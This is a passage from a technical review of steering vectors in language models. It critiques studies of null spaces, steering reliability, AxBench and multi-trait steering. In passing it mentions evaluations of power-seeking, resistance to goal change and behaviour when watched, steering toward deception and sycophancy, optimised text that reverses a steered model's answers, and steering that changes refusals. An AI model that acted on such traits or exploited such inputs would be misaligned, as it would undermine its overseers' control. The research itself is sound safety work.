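The algebra is correct for one prompt and small pushes, but the conclusion is about all prompts. J depends on the prompt, so for the conclusion to hold, v₀ must lie in J's null space for every prompt. Suppose a two-dimensional representation where the output depends only on h₁ for one prompt and only on h₂ for another. J has a nonzero null space for each prompt, but only the zero vector lies in both. Venkatesh and Kurapath correctly argue that more prompts do not help when they all share a null space, but whether they share one is an empirical question.

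A second argument in the paper uses changes of coordinates, such as a rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged. A change of coordinates alters the model's weights as well as the vector, so it doesn't show that two vectors are equivalent in the same model.

The paper estimates the size of the null space from the covariance of hidden states. It gives J an effective rank of 57 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the null space would cover 99% and 93% of the dimensions. An earlier version of the paper put the rank at about 3,200 of 4,096. Covariance shows where hidden states vary, but not which changes affect the output. An entry that equals 1 in every text has no variance, yet changing it could alter the output. *Concepts Whisper* also found that concept directions tend to avoid the directions of highest variance, so low variance is weak evidence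 that a direction is unused.

### Do the experiments show equivalence?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the two models. They added random orthogonal vectors to each steering vector and found little difference in the steered text. They also judged vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 to be equivalent.

Two vectors can have the same effect even if they are partly opposed. If two unit vectors have cosine c with each other and equal effects on one readout, each can have a cosine of up to √((1 + c)/2) with the readout direction, which is 0.48 for c = −0.54. But two vectors that have no effect also count as equivalent, so the comparison means little unless v itself steers the model.

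The added random vectors had a length of 1, and the paper does not give the length of v or of the hidden states. In the LLaMA model that Sadeghi and Becker measured, the variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01. With 4,096 coordinates, a typical hidden state would lie about 6.4 from its class average, so adding a vector of length 1 would be a small change. If v had a length of 5, adding a unit vector at right angles to it would give a vector whose cosine with v is 0.98. Similar text would then be unsurprising, whether or not the model has a large null space.

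The random vectors were not in the null space either. A vector in the null space would not shift the logits at all, but orthogonal vectors as long as v shifted them 54% to 105% as far as v did.

The paper also measures how much the logits change when steering uses v plus an orthogonal vector instead of v, and how much they change when it uses a random vector instead of v. In the earlier version, which covered formality, politeness and humour, the first change was 0.49 to 0.90 times the second. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that orthogonal additions preserve the output. However, the orthogonal vector added in the first comparison has length |v|, while the difference between v and the random vector in the second has length of about √2|v|. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the six reported ratios average 0.70.

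The same version used word lists and stylistic features to measure how strongly the text showed each trait. Random vectors alone achieved 96% to 101% of the effect of v. Either a random direction steers as well as a vector built from 50 contrasting pairs, or neither has much effect on the score. The second explanation is more likely, because random vectors usually have little effect. For example, if the score were 0.50 without steering, 0.51 with v and 0.50 with a random vector, the ratio of the two steered scores would be 98% even though v barely changed the score. The table of results omits the score without steering, which is needed to tell which explanation is right.

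The other measurements in that version do not support equivalence well. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected the scores under v and under v plus a random vector to be highly correlated, but with ten random vectors per trait the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. They also set a threshold of 0.2 for Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the main test, d was about 0.1, but in a second test with four kinds of prompts, all 24 values were above the threshold, from 0.21 to 0.63.

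The code vectors are better evidence that orthogonal directions can have the same effect. The author optimised each one to match a vector that visibly changed the output, and shortening them removed the effect.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

One vector can also have different effects on different texts. Gao and colleagues try to explain this with the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, published in May 2026. Under this hypothesis, the difference between two hidden states is a sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts.

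For a given text, let v_d be the hidden state of a version that expresses the target concept minus the hidden state of the original. The axis of the cylinder is v_d. Each concept's contribution to v_d has one part along the axis and one part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel out because the contributions add up to v_d.

A steering vector averaged over many texts will not exactly match the axis of any one text. The hypothesis describes the mismatch within a plane perpendicular to the axis, spanned by the target concept's part and the main direction of the other concepts' parts. If the mismatch points into a "sensitive sector" of this plane, the concept appears at a low steering coefficient. If it points into another sector, the concept appears only at a higher coefficient or not at all.

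Anyone who knows v_d and the steering vector can calculate the size of the mismatch. Gao and colleagues argue that these two vectors do not determine the sector, because many mixtures of concepts produce the same v_d when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the earlier example with a cruel–kind axis a, a deceptive–honest axis b and a third axis e, the vector (1, 1) equals a + e, 0.25a + 1.25b and −0.5a + 2.5b − e. If this vector is the difference between two texts, kindness could therefore rise by 1, rise by 0.25 or fall by 0.5.

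The published proof about sectors has a gap. It allows the other concepts' combined component perpendicular to the axis to differ in size from the target's, but these components cancel out, so they must be equal in size. Knowing v_d is not enough to determine the target concept's direction or whether its contribution is positive. Someone who also knew both could work out the sector, so the uncertainty is less fundamental than the paper suggests.

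The team used 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. To map the space around individual texts, they first optimised steering vectors of 20 different maximum lengths to make a target sentence more probable. They took the first principal component of these vectors as the axis and used the next two for the plane. Some directions in the plane raised the sentence's probability and others lowered it, and these regions stayed in roughly the same place as the push along the axis grew. But PCA returns an axis and a plane for almost any set of vectors. If the probability rises in one direction across a plane, it falls in the opposite direction, so this pattern can occur without a cylinder.

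In another experiment, they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each text's own v_d. The concept then appeared only at higher coefficients, and the text stayed coherent for longer. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking the perpendicular part also shortens the whole vector, which could cause both changes. For example, if the steering vector has a cosine of 0.5 with v_d, removing the perpendicular part halves the vector's length.

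The most direct test of unpredictability used pairs of texts for the same concept. If v_d determined the sector, texts with similar difference vectors should start to show the concept at similar coefficients. In Gemma, the correlation between the similarity of the difference vectors and the gap in coefficients was −0.034 and not statistically significant. Similarity therefore did not predict the gap, although noise in the generated text or in the measured coefficients could have hidden a relationship. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that they cannot verify directly.

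### Assumptions that could single out a direction

In a linear model, the shortest vector with a given effect is unique. In the opening example, the shortest vector that raises h₁ + h₂ by 1 is (0.5, 0.5, 0). But if ordinary text changes only h₁, the model uses the direction (1, 0, 0) instead. Which vector is shortest also depends on the inner product that defines length.

Another option is to prefer sparse descriptions, which have few active concepts. For the difference (1, 1), this rules out the mixture of three concepts, but a + e and 0.25a + 1.25b are tied with two each. Penalising the sum of the coefficients would favour the second (1.5 against 2), which may be the wrong mixture. Sparse autoencoders have the same limitation, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with features that shared a plane.

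Venkatesh and Kurapath also discuss statistical independence. Suppose a hidden state contains formality z₁ along v₁ and politeness z₂ along v₂. Then

z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ = (z₁ + z₂)v₁ + z₂(v₂ − v₁)

so v₁ and v₂ − v₁ describe the same data equally well. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and do not follow a normal distribution, only the first description has independent coefficients, apart from changes of scale and order. Formal text tends to be polite, however, so these two concepts would violate the assumption.

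Using data from several environments, such as medical, legal and creative writing, can remove associations that hold in only some of them. The argument for this assumes that the concepts affect the output in the same way in every environment, that the environments differ enough, and that no hidden factor influences both the environment and the output. It also requires at least one more environment than there are concept dimensions. Even then, the method recovers the concepts only up to an invertible transformation. For example, it could recover the sum and difference of kindness and honesty instead of the two concepts themselves, so it would not determine a set of named axes.

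Another proposal is to require steering vectors at successive layers to agree. In the linear approximation, this cannot remove the ambiguity, because a small push that has no effect on the output still has none after the next layer has processed it. In the earlier version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath left tests of independence, sparsity and several environments to future work.

Hidden states from ordinary text can provide information that steered outputs lack. In the opening example, they would show that the concept changes h₁ but not h₂. The post on code vectors proposes having the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its hidden states.

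## How reliably contrast vectors control a model

A steering vector can be useful even if the model does not use that direction itself, provided that the vector controls the output reliably. Reliability depends on the share of prompts on which the output moves the right way as well as the average effect. It also depends on whether the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt, whether the text stays fluent and relevant, and whether other behaviours change.

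An average can hide reversals. If a vector moves the output by +1 on 70 prompts and by −0.5 on 30, the average effect is

(70 × 1 − 30 × 0.5) / 100 = +0.55

The average shift isn't enough to judge how reliably a vector works, because an average of 0.55 can come from moving all 100 prompts by 0.55 or from moving some of them the wrong way. Counting the prompts that move the right way isn't enough either. If steering raises the log-odds of the target answer from −3 to −2, its probability rises from 5% to 12%, and the model still usually gives the other answer. A drop from 0.2 to −0.3 is a smaller change, but it makes the other answer more probable.

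### Forty behaviours in two models

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test of how steering effects vary from prompt to prompt. The team used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on traits such as religious belief, interest in science and power-seeking. Most sets came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection with 1,000 machine-written questions per behaviour. The team built CAA vectors for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat from 40% of the questions, chose a layer using another 10% and tested the vectors on the rest.

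For each question, they measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the difference is 0.5, 1 and 2.5 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1, even though adding the vector had three times the effect of subtracting it. A negative slope means that adding the vector tends to shift the model toward the other answer.

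Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, meaning that steering had the reverse effect, and for several behaviours almost half of the questions did. The slopes for willingness to accept a neutral change of goals clustered around a high median. For some less steerable behaviours, such as preferring short-term rewards, the slopes formed two separate clusters. A new search on the least steerable behaviours found the same best layer in almost every case, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures.

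Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. The model was easier to steer on questions about accepting a neutral goal when the target answer was (B), and on questions about its awareness of being a language model when the target was (A). Steering also tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The letters and words were balanced in the training questions, but the vector may still affect the answers unequally once later layers have processed it.

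Suppose a vector raises the target answer by 0.5 on every question but also raises "Yes" relative to "No" by 1. The effect is then +1.5 when the target is "Yes" and −0.5 when it is "No". If each is the target half of the time, the average effect is +0.5, even though the vector lowers the target answer on half of the questions. Answer format explained much of the variance between questions for some behaviours, but for others most of the variance remained unexplained.

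To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put it in either the user's message or the system message, which contains standing instructions for the model. On average, the vectors worked less well on the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. The behaviours that were easiest to steer on the original prompts were mostly also the easiest on the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so halving every effect would not change it.

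Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both versions of the prompt. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do. However, the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the difference in unsteered behaviour and the vector's relative effect was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues also found high correlations when they added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, meaning the behaviour and the questions that represent it, and less on the model.

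### Geometric signs of a reliable vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of these differences in the hidden states. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 behaviours from the same collection, and counted a question as reversed if adding the vector with a coefficient of 1 lowered the target answer's score relative to the other answer's. About a third of the questions were reversed, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

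The team compared seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No type was clearly best, and each produced reversals on 29% to 43% of questions. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so very different directions again had similar average effects.

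The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by that paper's first author, adds that vectors from different prompt types often worked on the same behaviours but not on the same questions. The effects of many pairs of prompt types had correlations above 0.8 across behaviours, but across individual questions the correlations varied widely and some were negative. One vector may therefore have the reverse of its intended effect on a question where another works as intended. Even for the six most steerable behaviours, the effect was reversed on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, depending on the prompt type. For these behaviours, the logit difference rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, and a rise of 2.1 is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 89%.

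Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be steerable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the contrast vector and the difference for each training pair. The other is the discriminability index, which compares the distance between two groups of projections with their spread:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of positive and negative examples on the contrast vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and d′ is 1 when both are 2. Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals, and the correlations were statistically significant.

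The lengths of the vectors give an idea of how much behaviours differ in the agreement between their training pairs. If two pairs have differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2), each difference has a length of 2.24, but their average, (1, 0), has a length of only 1 because the second coordinates cancel. In the thesis, the ratio of the length of each pair's difference to the length of the contrast vector was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and averaged more than 4 for the least steerable ones. If all the differences for a behaviour are equally long, their average cosine with the contrast vector is one divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. Even a good contrast vector therefore points in a considerably different direction from most individual pairs' differences.

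Agreement also affects how many examples are needed. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and the steerable behaviours reached a stable direction with fewer pairs. Researchers can therefore identify an unpromising vector before generating any steered text.

However, increasing agreement may not make a vector more reliable. When prompts included an instruction or worked examples, the differences agreed much more closely, and for two of these prompt types, most behaviours had a nearly stable vector after only 10 pairs. Yet these vectors were about as unreliable as the others, probably because every pair then contains the same contrast between two instructions, which gives the differences a shared component that may not help with steering. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format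 than for comparing formats.

### Does unreliability mean that the concept is nonlinear?

The thesis concludes that a single added vector is too simple for many behaviours. It moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction, so it cannot work well if different questions need different directions. For example, moving every weekday forward by one requires a different direction for each day. The lengths of the differences varied by a similar proportion for steerable and unsteerable behaviours, so the thesis attributes the failures to variation in direction rather than length.

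A concept can be linear even when agreement is low. Each pair's difference includes accidental features of the question and its two answers, so single differences may align poorly with a shared direction that averaging can still recover, as with antonym pairs. Low agreement could therefore come from noisy pairs, a behaviour made up of several separate traits, or a nonlinear concept.

How well the two classes separate doesn't show which of these explanations is right. For the less steerable behaviours, positive and negative examples overlapped along the contrast vector, but two trained classifiers found directions with little or no overlap. The thesis measured this separation on the 1,000 hidden states used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels, so showing that these behaviours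 have readable directions would require testing on new examples.

The predictors come from correlations in one model. The thesis acknowledges that a third factor, such as whether the model represents the behaviour consistently, might cause both agreement and steerability.

### Questions in a new format

Tan and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the multiple-choice format. Hao and colleagues made a larger change by using 540 new questions on nine traits. DeepSeek R1 wrote the questions to resemble what users might ask. Half the questions offered a choice, such as whether to follow instructions exactly or do what seems best. The others were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B graded each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two grades.

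On held-out questions from the original collection, the vectors increased the target behaviour at coefficients up to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and 6 in the 70B model. Larger coefficients reduced it, as the text became incoherent. On the new questions, the vectors produced only a faint trend in the expected direction at coefficients between −2 and 2, and no clear benefit overall.

Multiplying the trait and coherence grades could obscure a modest effect. If steering raises the trait grade from 5 to 6 but lowers coherence from 10 to 8, the product falls from 50 to 48. The main results also average over all nine traits, which could dilute the effect of a vector that works for one of them. The results are still a reason not to assume that a vector from multiple-choice answers will control ordinary conversation, and they do not contradict the better transfer that Tan and colleagues found after adding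 a single sentence.

Hao and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist damage from steering. The coherence grades support this because they fell more slowly in the 70B model, but the MMLU scores fell more in the 70B model than in the 8B model when the vectors came from the same number of pairs. However, the same coefficient may have steered one model more strongly than the other.

Their perplexity test is harder to interpret as evidence of damage. The team recorded the unsteered model's answers and measured the probability the steered model assigned to them. At a coefficient of 1, this probability fell for almost every combination of vector and topic. But it would also fall if steering worked perfectly, since a model that has become more power-seeking should assign lower probability to its earlier, modest answers. Measuring damage separately would require text whose probability should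 not depend on the trait.

A steered model can also be vulnerable to unusual inputs. Hao and colleagues used an optimisation program to find text that reversed a steered model's answers, although the text was garbled and users are unlikely to write it by accident. Steering can also have side effects on safety behaviour. Research from 2026 found that steering an unrelated trait can change whether a model refuses a request.

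### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared contrast vectors with other ways of controlling a model. For each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoder features. They collected 72 responses that contained each concept and 72 that did not.

In the benchmark's detection task, a method has to tell which texts contain the concept, including difficult cases in which a related word has another meaning. In its steering task, the method has to introduce the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the grades for concept, instruction-following and fluency, as in the tests of Reference-free Preference Steering. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any grade of 0 makes the score 0, so a method cannot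 make up for ignoring the instruction by mentioning the concept more often.

For each concept, the researchers tried 14 coefficients on five instructions, then used the best one on five other instructions. The table gives some of the results. The averages cover all four combinations of model and layer, and detection is measured by AUC.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering, 2B, layer 10 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 | Steering, average |
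|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.157 |
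| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a change to its hidden states. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, scored 0.676 on average, but it was tested only in the 2B model and on 20 concepts. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

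Here too, good detection was a poor guide to control. The difference of averages had the highest detection score, statistically tied with the linear probe and ReFT-r1, but it steered far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. The linear probe steered even worse. Choosing an autoencoder feature by how well it detected the concept, instead of by its description, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

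Prompting's steering scores also rose from about 0.7 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the difference of averages scored between 0.16 and 0.32 in both. Larger coefficients lowered the grade for following instructions with every steering method. In the earlier layers, increasing the coefficient first raised the concept grade and then lowered it, so no coefficient could make up for a poor direction.

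The difference of averages might have produced better vectors if Wu and colleagues had used better-matched pairs of responses. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so the vector also contains any systematic difference between the two models' styles. The responses with the concept came from a single genre (text, code or mathematics), while those without it came from all three. A classifier that only counted words had an average detection score of 0.914, which suggests that superficial cues were often enough to tell the texts apart.

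The autoencoder scores depend partly on the quality of the feature descriptions. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions often name specific words and miss more abstract properties. A feature may fail the test because its description is wrong, even if adding the feature has a consistent effect. The ranking is also based on topics unrelated to the instruction, so it may not hold for traits such as kindness, which a model can express in almost any answer.

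Later in 2025, Reference-free Preference Steering narrowed the gap with written prompts. It scored well above ReFT-r1 at the same layers of the Gemma 2 models, but prompts still did better in every model except the smallest. A written instruction is therefore the baseline for steering vectors that add a topic to an answer.

### Steering several traits at once

Coordinates would be most useful if one could set several at once, such as making a reply both concise and expert. Adding the vectors for the two traits favors the longer vector. For example, the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1) is (3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the first and 0.32 with the second.

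*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured this imbalance in Llama 3.2 3B. The longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14 and 1.6 times at layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed from layer to layer, so summing the vectors can favour different traits at different layers.

Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes this imbalance but leaves the overlap between them. At layer 14, the vectors for concise and expert had a cosine of −0.45, and those for casual and empathetic had a cosine of 0.46. Adding concise and expert at length 1 raises the projection on each by only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, because each partly cancels the other. Adding casual and empathetic raises each projection by 1.46. Different coefficients can correct for this. For example, adding concise and expert with a coefficient of 1/0.55, or about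 1.82, raises each projection by 1. This still doesn't show how far each projection has to move before the text becomes noticeably more concise or expert, and that distance can differ between traits.

ORBIT replaces the sum with a rotation that needs no further training:

1. For each trait, take the contrast vector and a second direction, at right angles to it, along which the differences between training pairs vary most.
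2. Combine these directions for all the chosen traits and find an orthogonal basis of the space they span.
3. At each token, project the hidden state on each contrast vector. If the projection is negative, use its size as that trait's weight. If it is zero or positive, set the weight to zero.
4. Add up the contrast vectors with these weights and scale the sum to length 1 to obtain a target direction t.
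5. Split the hidden state into a part inside the shared space and a part at right angles to it, and turn only the first part towards t.

The new state is

h′ = |h_in| t + h_⊥

where h_in is the part inside the space and h_⊥ is the rest. Suppose the first two coordinates are two trait axes and the third lies outside the space, and leave out the second direction for each trait. The state (−3, −4, 5) has weights of 3 and 4, so t = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The part inside the space has a length of 5, and the new state is (3, 4, 5). Both traits have changed sign, while the third coordinate and the total length have stayed the same.

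A rotation keeps the hidden state's length fixed, so it can't produce the very long hidden states that make text incoherent when the coefficient is too large. It has little effect if only a small part of the hidden state lies inside the shared space, so ORBIT can optionally push the hidden state further along the active traits.

The weights work only if a negative projection means that a trait is missing, which may not be true. Because hidden states share a large component, projections can be positive whether or not the trait is present. The weight would then always be zero, and the method would do nothing even where the trait is absent. Measuring projections from the midpoint between texts with and without the trait would avoid this problem.

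Ghasemi and colleagues tested all combinations of one, two or three traits from two sets of five on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set contained tones such as cautious and casual, and the other contained deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini rated each trait from 0 to 10. The main measure was the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes, with a negative sign unless every trait increased. Changes of +4 and +1 therefore give 2, while changes of +4 and −1 give −2, even though their ordinary average is +1.5.

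In the reported results, ORBIT produced stronger and more balanced changes than the other training-free methods, on both sets and in all three models, and kept the text more coherent. The comparison included summed contrast vectors, with coefficients as large as coherence allowed. The measure suits the purpose because it penalises methods that succeed on one trait at the expense of another. But it does not test whether traits outside the chosen combination stayed the same, as they would have to if the coordinates were independent.

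### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. Outside researchers generally cannot change the hidden states of the most capable commercial models, so results for those models depend on the companies that develop them.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that steering can have substantial average effects in a commercial model. As in the example of the 100 prompts, though, steering may still have had the opposite effect in some cases. Tan and colleagues found agreement between models of 2 and 70 billion parameters, which suggests that the same behaviours may remain difficult to steer in larger models, but a direct test would have to report the effect on each prompt.
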